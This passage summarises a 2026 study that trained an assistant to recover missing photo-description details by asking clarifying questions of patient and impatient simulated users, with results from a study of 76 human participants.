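Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, varied the user's patience instead. They removed between one and 15 details from detailed descriptions of photographs and trained an assistant to recover them by asking a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the assistant's final description, with no reward for asking itself. In training, the assistant had to keep asking until it had asked one question for every missing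 detail or the user stopped answering, so it did not have to discover questions by chance. A patient user answered every question, while an impatient one stopped at a random point, on average after about two thirds of them.

With a patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details, compared with 78.2% for the assistant trained with patient users and 76.4% for the one trained with impatient users. When they couldn't ask questions, all three recovered between 14% and 18%, so nearly all the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

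Pranav M R and colleagues expected that training with impatient users might teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. Yet with impatient users it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with patient users. This may be because the reward counted every missing detail equally, so no detail was especially valuable to ask about first. Under this reward, the best strategy is to get as many details as possible from each question, whether the number of answers is fixed or random. The impatient user also left at a time unrelated to what the assistant asked, so the assistant could not learn to hold the user's attention. Neither user minded long questions, and the questions were 22 to 37 words longer after training.

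The trained assistants were less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could end the questioning themselves, they usually asked fewer questions than before and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Questions did not reduce the reward, so stopping early could only lose details. However, their training had never included this decision.

Real people did not behave like either simulated user. In one study, 76 participants each described a photograph in their own words and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the assistant trained with patient users, they answered 2.8 questions per picture and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained model. The final descriptions and images were also closer to the originals, and people read and wrote more in total, about 267 words compared with 195. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest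 that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, their patience depends on what the assistant has already asked, which neither simulated user allowed for.
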